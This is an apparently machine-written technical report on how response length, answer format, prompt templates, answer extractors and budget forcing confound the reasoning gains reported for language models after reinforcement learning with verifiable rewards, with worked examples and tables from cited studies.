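# Chain-of-thought length and output format as drivers of reported reasoning gains

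## Reasoning training and what changes along with accuracy

Reasoning training is a stage of language model training in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming, and a program rewards the attempts that reach the right answer. Models score far higher on reasoning tests after this stage. Their answers also often become several times longer and settle into a fixed layout, with the working in one place and the final answer in another. Length and layout affect test scores too, so we can't tell from a higher score alone how much better the model has become at reasoning.

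A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, then picks one. Whatever it writes before its final answer is its chain of thought. Users can get a model to write a chain of thought without special training by showing it a few worked examples or adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. This raises accuracy on complex tasks.

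Evaluators set a token budget, the maximum number of tokens a model may generate for one question. The response length is the number of tokens it actually generates, which can be far below the budget. A response is truncated if it reaches the budget before giving a final answer, and it then normally counts as wrong, however good the reasoning was.

### One step of training

The usual method of reasoning training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where "verifiable" means that a program can check the answer. The starting model is the saved copy of the model from which a training run begins. Papers often call it the base model, which can mislead because it suggests a raw predictor of web text. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) used a small model called Qwen3.5-4B as their base. Before they trained it, it already wrote about 27,000 tokens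 per problem, when allowed that many, on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition whose answers are whole numbers. The reported gain is the trained model's accuracy minus the starting model's, both measured on the same evaluation.

Many RLVR runs use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question the model writes a group of answers, say 16. A program compares each final answer with the key and gives it a reward *r*, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Each answer then gets an "advantage":

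*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*

Here *m* is the mean reward of the group and *s* is its standard deviation. The training step makes the tokens of answers with a positive *A* more probable and the tokens of answers with a negative *A* less probable, and it limits how far one update can move the model. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right. The mean is 0.25, each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, then *r* − *m* is zero for every answer and the question provides no training signal.

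The program checks only the final answer, but every token of the response gets the same *A*. In a correct response, a needless restatement of the problem gets as much credit as the decisive step. Training can therefore spread any style that tends to accompany right answers, including their layout. If the program looks for the final number inside a box, a correct number outside the box may get no reward.

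### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known case of accuracy and length rising together is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3 Base, skipping the usual stage in which a model first imitates written solutions. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question. The model received one reward for a correct answer and another, of equal weight, for enclosing its reasoning in the prescribed tags. Accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over single attempts, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The average response grew steadily during training, and an increasing share of the text consisted of checking, backtracking and trying other approaches. Guo and colleagues say the model learned to solve problems with more thinking time, and they credit the extra time with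 helping the new strategies develop.

Two details of the run make the curves hard to interpret. The accuracy curve comes from AIME and the length curve from the training questions, so they do not describe the same answers. Also, at step 8,200 the team doubled the cap on response length during training, from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and accuracy and length both jumped. This change is the closest thing in the run to an experiment on length, and it suggests that the old cap was holding the score down. But a higher cap both lets the model finish answers that would have been cut off and lets training reward longer reasoning, and we can't tell from the jump which of these mattered.

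The gradual rise in response length is even weaker evidence. Longer reasoning may have produced the right answers, but training may instead have taught better methods that happen to take more words, or the algorithm may have lengthened the text independently of either. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that GRPO has a bias that favours length in wrong answers. The preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) notes that PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, has a penalty that accumulates token by token and may keep responses short. The choice of algorithm can therefore change the length curve on its own. The reflective style is not a clear sign of new ability either. Liu and colleagues found phrases such as "wait" and "Aha" in the output of DeepSeek-V3-Base before any reinforcement learning, and found that self-reflection in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers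 did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

In other runs, length and accuracy did not always rise together. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports a set of similar runs on open models. DeepSeek-Math-7B more than tripled its score in 80 iterations while its responses grew from about 300 tokens to over 1,200, much as in the DeepSeek run. Mistral-7B-v0.1, however, often reached the length limit, which the study links to unstable training that fills answers with repetition. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) tested the relationship more directly by rewarding longer responses in models that answer questions about images. The responses grew substantially, but accuracy stayed roughly the same.

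The relation between length and accuracy changes sign when we compare many answers from one model instead of one model at many stages of training. *Re²* (2026) reports 128 sampled answers per problem, and the longer ones were less often right, both over the whole dataset and within single problems. This doesn't prove that length does harm. The suggested explanation is that a bad start leads the model to write more and still fail. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) supports a similar reading. For one small reasoning model, the raw correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25, but it shrank to about zero among answers that followed the same plan and differed only in wordiness. The same held for nearly all the reasoning models in the study. The exceptions were one set of released weights and, on easy school problems, models without reasoning training, where longer versions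 did somewhat better.

### Why length can matter in principle

Length still matters. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, has a fixed number of layers and runs through them once per token. In one pass it can do many computations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. When it writes a token and reads it back, it starts a new pass with an intermediate result in hand. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer of fixed depth with *T* tokens of chain of thought can compute whatever a circuit of *T* logic gates can, using about one token per gate. Without those tokens it can solve only problems that very shallow parallel circuits can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that for an input of *n* tokens,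 a number of steps proportional to log *n* adds little. A number proportional to *n* lets the model simulate any finite-state machine, which a transformer that answers at once cannot do if standard conjectures in complexity theory hold. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, showed that for any reasonable allowance of *r*(*n*) steps, with *r*(*n*) at least *n*, raising the allowance to *r*(*n*)^(1+ε) makes new problems solvable, however small ε is.

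Li and colleagues also tested the idea on small transformers that they trained from scratch. One task was to apply a long series of reorderings to five objects and report the result. Models that had to answer at once mostly scored about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five, while models that wrote down each intermediate arrangement solved the task well. The content of the written tokens matters. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model that wrote a row of dots in place of its working did no better than when it answered directly. Their theory accounts for this, since a dot passes no result to the next step.

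These theorems concern what some setting of the weights could compute as inputs grow. They don't establish whether reinforcement learning finds such a setting, or whether the three-thousandth token of a particular AIME solution is needed to reach the answer.

### Four ways for a score to rise

A reported gain can come from at least four sources. The first is that the answer extractor, the program that reads the model's answers, now finds answers it used to miss, which raises the score even if the model is no better at mathematics.

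Reasoning training can also raise accuracy by getting the model to finish within its token budget, and this effect can be very large. Zavidnyi and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-4B ran out of tokens on every AIME problem with a budget of 4,000, 95% of the time with 8,000, and about 7% of the time with 64,000. They then trained it with a cap of 4,000 tokens and no reward for unfinished answers. Its average response, measured with a budget of 64,000, shrank from about 27,000 tokens to about 5,000, and its accuracy at 4,000 tokens rose by 34.8 percentage points. The score alone does not show how much of this gain came from finishing within the budget and how much from using the 4,000 tokens better.

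The third source is longer reasoning, where the model gets a question right because it uses more tokens on it. This benefit seems to have a limit. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares models from the same training set-up with different length controls, and accuracy peaks at an intermediate average length, then levels off or falls.

The fourth is better reasoning at the same length, which is probably what most people think of when they hear that training improved a model's reasoning. If answers get shorter while accuracy improves, that at least suggests something other than extra length is involved. *LORE* (2025) reports this pattern on a task of judging whether search results fit a query, where a short chain of deductions is enough. But higher accuracy may not mean better reasoning. In *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025), one model trained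 on a puzzle about number sequences soon wrote much shorter answers, while another, with an added reward for format, kept roughly its original length. Both ended at similar accuracy. The second model wrote Python code in nearly every answer but didn't work through the code to get its result, and the researchers suspect that both models relied on comparable shortcuts.

An invented example shows how the four can add up. A test has 100 questions and a budget of 4,000 tokens. The starting model scores 40 and the trained model 70, and to keep things simple the trained model loses none of the original 40. The 30 new points divide like this:

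| Source of the gain | Starting model | Trained model | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer now read | Gives the right number in a sentence; the program looks only in a box | Puts the same number in the box | 6 |
| Output now finishes | Still working at 4,000 tokens; would be right at 7,000 | Right at 3,500 tokens | 9 |
| Longer reasoning | Wrong after 600 tokens | Right after 2,000 tokens, wrong if stopped at 600 | 8 |
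| Better reasoning at the same length | Wrong after 600 tokens | Right after 600 tokens | 7 |

The gain shrinks as controls are added one at a time. Scoring with a program that finds answers wherever they appear in the output raises the starting model's score by 6 points and reduces the gain to 24. Giving both models a budget of 8,000 tokens raises the starting model's score by another 9 points and reduces the gain to 15. When limited to the 600 tokens that the starting model used, the trained model still answers 7 of those 15 questions correctly.

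Even in this simple example, it is debatable whether the 9 points reflect better reasoning. The trained model did in 3,500 tokens what took the starting model 7,000, and someone limited to 4,000 tokens would call that better reasoning. The 9 points count toward the gain if both models get a budget of 4,000 tokens, but not if both get 8,000. Real answers are also harder to classify than those in the table. One answer can be both unfinished and badly laid out, so the share of the gain attributed to each source can depend on which control is applied first.

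We therefore want to know how much of a reported gain remains under each of these controls: the same prompt, the same method of extracting answers, the same token budget and the same response length. It is a separate question whether the part that depends on length should count against the claim that training produced a general reasoning ability.

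## Answer format: the prompt, the reward and the program that reads the answer

"Format" can refer to three separate parts of an experiment. The prompt template is the fixed text, including any special tokens, that evaluators put around a question before the model sees it. The training reward may require a certain form of answer, such as a number inside \boxed{}, the typesetting command that draws a box around a result. The answer extractor is the program that finds the answer in the finished response and scores it. These parts can be mismatched. For example, a team can train a model to box its answers, then test it with a prompt that doesn't mention a box and an extractor that reads only boxed answers.

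Giving both models the same template and extractor can still favour the trained model, because it has often been trained with that template and the box, and the starting model has not.

### The template and the starting score

Liu and colleagues, who found the length bias in GRPO, also tested different templates, and no template, on Qwen2.5-Math, the Alibaba family of mathematics models that many RLVR papers start from. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) summarise the result in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They write that the template changes these models' mathematics scores significantly, and that the models can do significantly better without one. A template can therefore lower the starting score, and training may then raise the score partly by getting the model used to the template. The reported gain includes any improvement of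 this kind.

Wang and colleagues tested how much a better prompt improves scores without any change to the model's weights. They placed one solved problem, with a solution the model had written itself, before each test question. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 51.0% to 75.4%. Reinforcement learning on the same problem raised it to 79.2%, so the prompt alone produced 24.4 of the 28.2 points gained. The 1.5B version gained less from the prompt, scoring 36.0% with no example, 59.0% with one, and 72.8% after training. The choice of example also mattered a lot. With four examples from Qwen's own evaluation code, the 7B model reached only 59.2% on MATH500, and its average over six tests was slightly lower than with no example. A worked example may improve the reasoning as well as the layout, so we shouldn't attribute all 24.4 points to format. But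 the prompt produced them without training, so anyone who compares the trained model with the original model given no example attributes those points to training.

The wording of a request can matter even more. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, tested a small general model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Their strict extractor accepted only a number written after four hash signs. The starting model scored 11.1% with the default prompt, 54.4% with a rephrased prompt and 55.5% with one worked example. The trained model scored between 72% and 75% under all three. The measured gain from training was therefore 64, 20 or 17 points, depending on the prompt.

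The way the model picks its tokens has a similar effect. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (Xin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8% on MATH500 when it always took the most probable next token and 61.7% when it sampled with some randomness. Models trained for correctness scored 73.0% and 74.0%, so the gain from training was 22 points in the first setting and 12 in the second. Repetition may explain some of this, because a response stuck in a loop can be truncated. Wang and colleagues found that as many as 40% of the 1.5B model's MATH500 responses, and 20% of the 7B model's, ended in repeated text, compared with about 2% for a small Llama model.

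In a 2025 essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven reinforcement-learning papers with official scores for the same models. In most of the papers the starting score was below the official one, according to the summary in Lyu's *Same Answer, New Box* (2026). Chandak et al. name answer format and parsing among the causes, argue that part of the reported gains comes from under-measuring the starting model, and ask teams to publish individual outputs so that others can rescore them. An official score also comes from a particular prompt, presumably one that suits the model, so the gap doesn't establish which score is right, but it does show that the starting score depends partly on how researchers choose to test the model.

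Lyu's figures for one pair of models show that the uncertainty can lie almost entirely in the score before training. SimpleRL-Zoo reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38.0% before training and 56.6% after on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. Lyu ran the same two models and got 24.0% and 55.8% with an extractor that reads only the boxed answer, and 53.6% and 57.4% with one that also accepts answers in the text. The three scores for the starting model span about 30 points, while those for the trained model lie within two points of each other. The published and new runs differ in questions, prompts and sampling, so we can't use one to correct the other.

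Better prompts do not remove every gain. Lyu cites two 2026 studies, *Reachability Is Not Realization* and *Pass@k Is Not a Property of a Model*, which controlled the prompt format for each model and found that part of the gain remained. In *Test-Time RL Alignment Exposes Task Familiarity Artifacts in LLM Benchmarks* (2026), Wang and Heckel first used reinforcement learning to adapt every model, including the starting model, to the form and content of the test, and the gap then largely disappeared. This control is much more demanding than a matched prompt because it gives the starting model some training, so it can remove real improvement along with the effect of unfamiliarity with the test.

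### Rewarding the form and ignoring the answer

If getting used to a format explains much of the gain, a reward for format alone should produce much of it. Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They first trained the model on a single problem, copied to fill each batch, which raised its MATH500 score from 36.0% to 72.8%, almost as much as training on 1,209 problems did. They then changed the reward to 1 whenever the program could parse a final answer from the response, right or wrong, and 0 otherwise.

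| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Minerva Math | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 6.7 | 8.1 | 17.6 |
| Format reward, 1,209 problems | 65.0 | 8.3 | 17.6 | 28.7 |
| Format reward, one problem | 65.4 | 8.8 | 22.1 | 29.2 |
| Correctness reward, 1,209 problems | 73.6 | 17.1 | 32.4 | 35.9 |
| Correctness reward, one problem | 72.8 | 15.4 | 29.8 | 35.0 |

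With the larger training set, the format reward produced 77% of the correctness reward's gain on MATH500 and 61% on average. On AIME, the format reward raised the score by only 1.6 points, compared with 10.4 for the correctness reward. AIME has just 30 problems, so small differences in score mean little.

Almost none of the 29 points on MATH500 came from correct answers that the starting model had already written outside the box. Wang and colleagues had another language model, QwQ-32B, judge whether each response contained the correct answer anywhere. By that measure the starting model scored 35.8%, practically the same as the 36.0% from the ordinary extractor. That extractor came from Qwen's evaluation code. When it finds no box, it looks for phrases such as "the answer is", and if there are none, it takes the last number in the text.

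So the format reward led the model to reach more right answers, although the reward didn't depend on correctness. The repetition suggests that training on format may teach the model to finish, since a response that repeats itself until it hits the limit may contain nothing the program can parse and so earn no reward. Learning to finish is useful, but it's different from moving an answer to a new place. The gain from a format *reward* can therefore differ greatly in size from the format gain as this report defines it (the part that disappears when one extractor reads both models' answers wherever they are stated), even in the same experiment.

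Other weak training signals had similar effects. Wang and colleagues trained with no reward, using only an entropy term that pushes the model to spread its probability over more tokens. After 20 steps the score on MATH500 was 63.4%, though further training of this kind soon reduced the output to random text. Training with wrong answer keys for 90% of the problems still gave 67.8%. These results suggest that the starting model had a fault that almost any training signal could correct. But training with the correctness reward still scored about 6 to 7 points higher on average than training with the format reward, and accuracy on several tests kept rising after the share of boxed answers had levelled off. Wang and colleagues conclude that fixing the format accounts for a lot of the gain, but not all of it.

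Xin and colleagues tried to close the remaining gap with a reward for length. Their format reward is 1 if the answer passes a check by a symbolic mathematics program, which tests its form and not its value. For length, let *x* be the length of a response as a fraction of the maximum, and let *p* be the preferred fraction, normally one half. The length reward is then

*R* = 1 − (1 − *x*/*p*)² if *x* is at most *p*

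*R* = 1 − 2((*x* − *p*)/(1 − *p*))² if *x* is greater than *p*

A response of a quarter of the maximum length gets 0.75, one of half the maximum gets 1, and one of the full length gets −1. Responses in the wrong format can't earn a positive total whatever their length. The program never uses the correct answer. The scores below are averages over MATH500, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, another school competition.

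| Starting model | Before training | Format reward | Format and length | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 43.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after extra mathematics training | 18.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 | 38.7 |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 31.8 | 32.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 13.1 |

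The format reward alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points, compared with 16.4 for the correctness reward. The two curves were nearly the same for the first 15 training steps, to which Xin and colleagues attribute about 85% of the total improvement. The format-only model then stopped improving. On three tests they consider uncontaminated by the model's original training data, the average score was 5.2% before training, 14.6% with the format reward, 16.3% with the correctness reward and 18.8% with a combined format and length reward.

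The apparent lead of format and length over correctness on the 7B model depends on very few problems. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and the model answered each once, so a single problem is worth 3.3 points on that test. Two extra AIME problems account for more than half of the 3.8-point lead in the average. Results also differ widely between model families. The format reward recovered 91% of the correctness gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but 58% for the Llama model and 44% for Mathstral. Xin and colleagues used Qwen's template for every model, and with it DeepSeek-Math-7B solved 1% of MATH500 before training. A score that low probably reflects the template more than the model's mathematical ability, and a percentage improvement over a baseline of 0.3 is not meaningful.

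They interpret their results as evidence that reinforcement learning activates knowledge already in the model, and they accept that the method needs a starting model with strong latent ability. Qwen2.5-Math has unusually strong latent ability, so it is a poor basis for general claims about reasoning training.

Later work mostly agrees on the direction of the effect but not its size. Lyu reports that in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), a reward for merely writing a box raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 13.8 points, about half the gain from the true reward. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Du and colleagues tracked models through training with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate features. They found that reinforcement learning mainly strengthened features for formatting, such as the marks that set off an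 answer. Measured accuracy also rose far more when scoring required the trained format than when it was lenient.

### Scoring the same outputs twice

None of these training experiments measures how much of the gain in an already released model comes from the extractor. Lyu did this by keeping the outputs fixed and changing only the program that reads them. Let acc(*M*, *h*) be the accuracy of model *M* when extractor *h* reads its outputs, where *h* comes from public code. Let *w* be a second extractor that accepts a stated answer in the box or in the text, by the same rules for both models. Then

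reported gain = acc(trained, *h*) − acc(start, *h*)

gain under *w* = acc(trained, *w*) − acc(start, *w*)

format gain = reported gain − gain under *w*

The format share is the format gain divided by the reported gain. Rearranging the terms gives a more intuitive version:

format gain = [acc(start, *w*) − acc(start, *h*)] − [acc(trained, *w*) − acc(trained, *h*)]

The first bracket is the accuracy that *h* misses in the starting model, and the second is the accuracy it misses in the trained model. An extractor that misses the same amount in both produces no format gain, even if that amount is large.

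Lyu compares Qwen2.5-7B with its SimpleRL-Zoo successor on 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science. On a question about a runner's average speed, the starting model ends its response by writing that the correct answer is B, 5 m/s, and the trained model ends with a B in a box. Both are right, but an extractor that reads only the box marks only the trained model correct. Over all 500 questions, the gain measured with that extractor is 30.6 points. With Lyu's extractor, the starting model scores 78.4% and the trained model 88.2%, a gain of 9.8 points. The format gain is the difference between the two gains, 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain.

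Even the 9.8 figure is too high. Lyu's extractor found no answer in 56 of the starting model's 500 outputs, compared with only 7 of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, the extractor from Qwen's code found the right letter, usually because the model had copied the whole option on a line of its own. Counting those 43 answers raises the starting model's score by 8.6 points.

| Extractor applied to the same ARC-Challenge outputs | Gain in points |
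|---|---|
| MATH benchmark code (last box only) | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero code (last box) | +30.6 |
| Lyu's extractor | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math code (box, then letters in the text) | +1.0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals (a line that begins "Answer:") | −1.8 |

The full study covers seven pairs of models, each made up of a starting model and the same model after training with RLVR alone. SimpleRL-Zoo supplied trained versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The other two trained models were the SimpleRL-Zero version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the Open-Reasoner-Zero version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Lyu copied extractors from six public sources: the four in the table plus EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness and the training library verl, whose extractors read only free-form answers. Each model answered up to 500 questions from each of eight tests, with at most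 2,048 tokens per answer.

Each question was given to the models with two different prompts. One included instructions to reason step by step and put a single letter in a box, and the other had no instructions about format. The default template of the Qwen2.5-Math models already includes an instruction to use a box, so the second prompt was not entirely neutral.

The main result concerns three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics: MMLU, its harder version MMLU-Pro, and ARC-Challenge. People often take gains on such tests as evidence that training on mathematics carries over to other subjects. Lyu counted only comparisons where the reported gain was clearly positive and the new extractor could read at least half of each model's outputs, at similar rates for both models. This left 46 comparisons from four pairs, all with 7B models. The criteria excluded DeepSeek-Math-7B, which showed no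 clear gain, and Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose untrained version nearly always ran out of tokens.

In those 46 comparisons, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with Lyu's extractor on the same outputs. The pooled format share, calculated by summing the gains before dividing, is 82%, with a 95% interval of 77% to 87% that reflects only uncertainty from the choice of questions. The gains differ between extractors because the trained models boxed their answers more often. Among outputs with a readable answer, 58% from the trained models contained a box, compared with 27% from the starting models. Cut-off responses don't explain this difference, because it was even larger on questions where neither model reached the token limit.

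Since Lyu wrote the second extractor, it could have created the result. As a check, two of Anthropic's Claude models identified the final answer letter in each of 2,720 sampled responses, and a third Claude model decided the cases where they differed. None of them had access to the answer key or to the name of the model that wrote each response. Their readings give a format share of 77%. Where Lyu's extractor found a letter, the Claude models found the same one 98.6% of the time. In about a tenth of the responses, they found an answer that the extractor had missed, and those answers were right more often for the trained models. The outcome was inconclusive by the criterion Lyu had set in advance for whether the Claude models and the extractor agreed on the format share. No person has read the responses, but both methods attribute most of the reported gain to format.

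### How far the 82% reaches

The pooled format share of 82% depends heavily on which public extractors go into the formula. Two box-first extractors, which run essentially the same rule, supply 89% of the reported gain behind that figure, and their format shares are 85% and 83%. The share is 56% for the extractor from Qwen's code, which also accepts letters in the text. Lyu chose to apply the box-first extractors to these tests, which the extractors' own repositories do not do. The 82% therefore mainly reflects what happens when a box-first program reads general multiple-choice answers, and it is much less informative about evaluations that also read the text. Almost all the gain also comes from Qwen models.

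The format gain nearly vanishes on the kind of mathematics the models were trained for. In MATH-500 and GSM8K, where the answer is a number or expression, 96% to 97% of the readable outputs from both kinds of model contained a box. Over eight comparisons on these tests, the gains totalled 77.8 points with the box-only extractor and 76.8 with Lyu's, or nearly 10 points per comparison with either. The trained models therefore did give more correct answers on these tests. The two extractors that take the last number in a response understated the gain, giving roughly a quarter less than Lyu's. The results on other kinds of test were too unstable to show whether format gain is associated with unfamiliar subjects or with multiple choice.

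The format share was also close to zero for one larger model. Lyu compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with a recipe called DAPO, on the same multiple-choice tests. The format share was 2%, with an interval from −19% to 20%, and almost all of the average gain of about 10 points remained. The 32B starting model used a box in 99% of its outputs when asked for one, and the trained model used one in only 15% when not asked. The two models therefore differed little in where they put their answers. Before generating these outputs, Lyu had declared that a share below 40% would mean the main result was specific to models of 7B and below. But this pair differs from the others in training recipe and laboratory as well as size, and we can't tell from a single pair which of these matters.

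The 82% figure is also not an estimate for the gains that the releases published. The SimpleRL-Zoo team used its own prompt, sampled with more randomness, allowed up to 16,000 tokens and used a script based on Qwen's code. No extractor reproduces the team's published MMLU scores from Lyu's outputs. Qwen's rule, the closest to the published method, gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B a loss of 12 points, whereas the published result was a gain of 18.6. *General-Reasoner* (2025), a separate paper, reports a gain of 3.8 points on MMLU-Pro for Qwen2.5-7B after the same training. That is closer to the changes Lyu's extractor gives (+2.4 or −1.6 points, depending on the prompt) than to those from the box-only extractor (+15.6 or +25.2). Lyu also examined how 18 recent releases produced their multiple-choice results outside the training domain. Of 17 such results, 13 came from reading generated text, so they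 could include format gain, but nobody has measured how much.

Changing the prompt can alter the format share more than any choice of extractor rules. In an early trial with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MMLU, Lyu replaced the template's default instruction with another request for a boxed letter. The format share was 31%, compared with 88% and 86% for the same pair of models on the same test in the main study. With the new instruction, 45% of the starting model's outputs and 24% of the trained model's had no readable answer. Among the readable outputs, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 55.8% and 56.7%, so most of the remaining gain came from giving a readable answer more often.

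Lyu's formula counts that as a gain in answers. It isn't a reading error, but it isn't obviously better reasoning either.

It resembles what Wang and colleagues saw when they used a format reward to train a model to finish its responses. The extractor reads both models' outputs correctly, and the trained model just gives an answer more often.

### When the extractor changes the direction of a gain

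Chang and colleagues also scored the same outputs with different programs, but they trained the models themselves, so they could vary the reward too. Their strict extractor takes the number after the four hash signs. Their lenient one does the same but, if there is no such number, takes the last number in the response. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct gained 64.3 points by the strict extractor and 4.6 by the lenient one. SmolLM2, a similarly small model, gained 31.3 and 5.2. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 13.9 points by the strict extractor but lost 0.2 by the lenient one.

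Changing the reward confirmed that most of the small Qwen model's strict gain came from the hash-sign requirement. When Chang and colleagues dropped that requirement but still rewarded correct answers, the strict gain fell from 62.7 points to 7.3, averaged over three runs. When they asked for and rewarded a box instead, the gain was 6.9 points, against 69.1 with the hash signs. They suggest that this model could already put its answer in a box but had to learn to use the hash signs. SmolLM2's answers were not easy to extract in either format at the start, and it gained about 30 points with each.

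Two human annotators then judged 625 responses by the answer each one committed to. For the small Qwen model on GSM8K, they found an improvement of between 2.1 and 4.8 points, depending on how unclear cases are treated. The sample is too small to rule out a loss or a much larger gain, but it does show that strict scoring inflates the gain by at least 34 points compared with the human judgments.

On MATH500, the choice of extractor changed the sign of a comparison. Chang and colleagues trained one Qwen2.5-7B model to use hash signs and another to use the box, then tested both models with prompts asking for each format. They subtracted the hash-trained model's lead over the box-trained model under the box prompt from its lead under the hash prompt. A positive result means that models do better when the prompt matches their training. The result was +9.4 points with the strict extractor and −7.2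 with Math-Verify, a public program that parses the whole response, and neither interval includes zero.

A model can also write the wrong value after the marker. In 67 of 500 responses, the model trained on hash signs put the correct answer in a box and then wrote a different one after the hash signs. In one case it worked out −50 and reported 50. A strict extractor marks these responses wrong, while a more lenient one may accept them. People can reasonably disagree about which is correct.

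Training on one format can make the model worse at another that it could already use. Before training, when asked to put its answer after hash signs, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did so in 95% of responses. After training with the box, that share fell by 35 to 74 points in four of five runs and rose slightly in the fifth. An extractor that looks for hash signs would then miss more of the trained model's answers than the untrained model's, and the format gain would be negative. Lyu saw this with a Llama model whose training had moved its answers out of the places that the new extractor checks. Scores from that extractor fell by 19 points, although the trained model was slightly more accurate on the responses the extractor could read.

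In *R3L*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn of the same effect in their own results. They train models to put the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. They note that on tests far from the training data, scores after training can fall below those from just asking for a boxed answer.

These reversals depend on a mismatch between the format a model usually produces and the format the extractor accepts. When Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on competition mathematics with the boxed answer format it already used, the strict and lenient gains were the same in two of three runs and differed by 0.4 points in the third.

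## Budget forcing: cutting reasoning short and making it longer

Lyu could keep the outputs fixed and change only the program that read them. But to compare two models at the same length, researchers have to change what at least one of them writes, or choose which of its answers to count. There are at least four ways to do this, and a paper could describe any of them as using "the same budget".

An evaluator can control reasoning length in four ways. The simplest is a hard cap, the ordinary token budget, under which a truncated response normally counts as wrong. The second is a cap with a forced answer, where the evaluator ends the model's reasoning at the limit and makes it answer at once. The third is an exact length, where the evaluator also makes the model continue if it tries to stop early. The fourth is a matched average, where the evaluator picks settings under which both models average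 the same number of tokens per question over the whole test, though their lengths on any single question can differ.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Model A writes 500 tokens on each of 100 questions and gets 60 right. Model B writes 400 tokens on each of the 50 easy questions and gets them all right. It writes 3,000 tokens on each of the 50 hard ones and gets 40 right. With no limit, B leads by 90 to 60. Suppose that if we stop B on the hard questions and demand an answer, it gets 12 right after 600 tokens and 20 after 1,000. Suppose also that making the models continue to 1,000 tokens sometimes leads them to abandon a right answer, so that A loses 2 right answers and B loses 15 on the easy questions.

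| What we hold fixed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1,000 tokens, unfinished answers wrong | 60 | 50 |
| Cap of 1,000 tokens, then a forced answer | 60 | 70 |
| Exactly 1,000 tokens | 58 | 55 |
| Average of 500 tokens | 60 | 62 |

Under the hard cap, B loses all 50 hard questions, and forcing an answer recovers 20 of them. In the last row, a 600-token cap with a forced answer lowers B's average to 500 tokens, because B writes 400 tokens on half the questions and 600 on the rest. Each row is a legitimate measurement, but someone who reports only one could call either model better, depending on the row.

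### How budget forcing works

Budget forcing, which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues introduced in *s1* (2025), is the usual way to force an answer or set an exact reasoning length. It works because reasoning models write their reasoning first, then a special end-of-thinking marker, then the answer. A program counts the tokens as the model writes them and intervenes at one of two points.

To cap the length of the reasoning, the program inserts the end-of-thinking marker when the number of thinking tokens reaches the limit. It may also add the words "Final Answer:". The model then gives its best current answer.

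To set a minimum, the program blocks the marker if the model starts to write it too early, and adds the word "Wait" to the reasoning. The model reads this as part of its own text and continues. In one example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets 2 and starts to end its reasoning. After the inserted "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets 3.

Stating a token limit in the prompt is simpler, but the model in this study couldn't count its tokens reliably and kept to the limit in only two of five test runs. When Muennighoff and colleagues limited the number of steps instead, with each step meant to be about 100 tokens, the model wrote fewer but longer steps, and the total number of tokens hardly changed.

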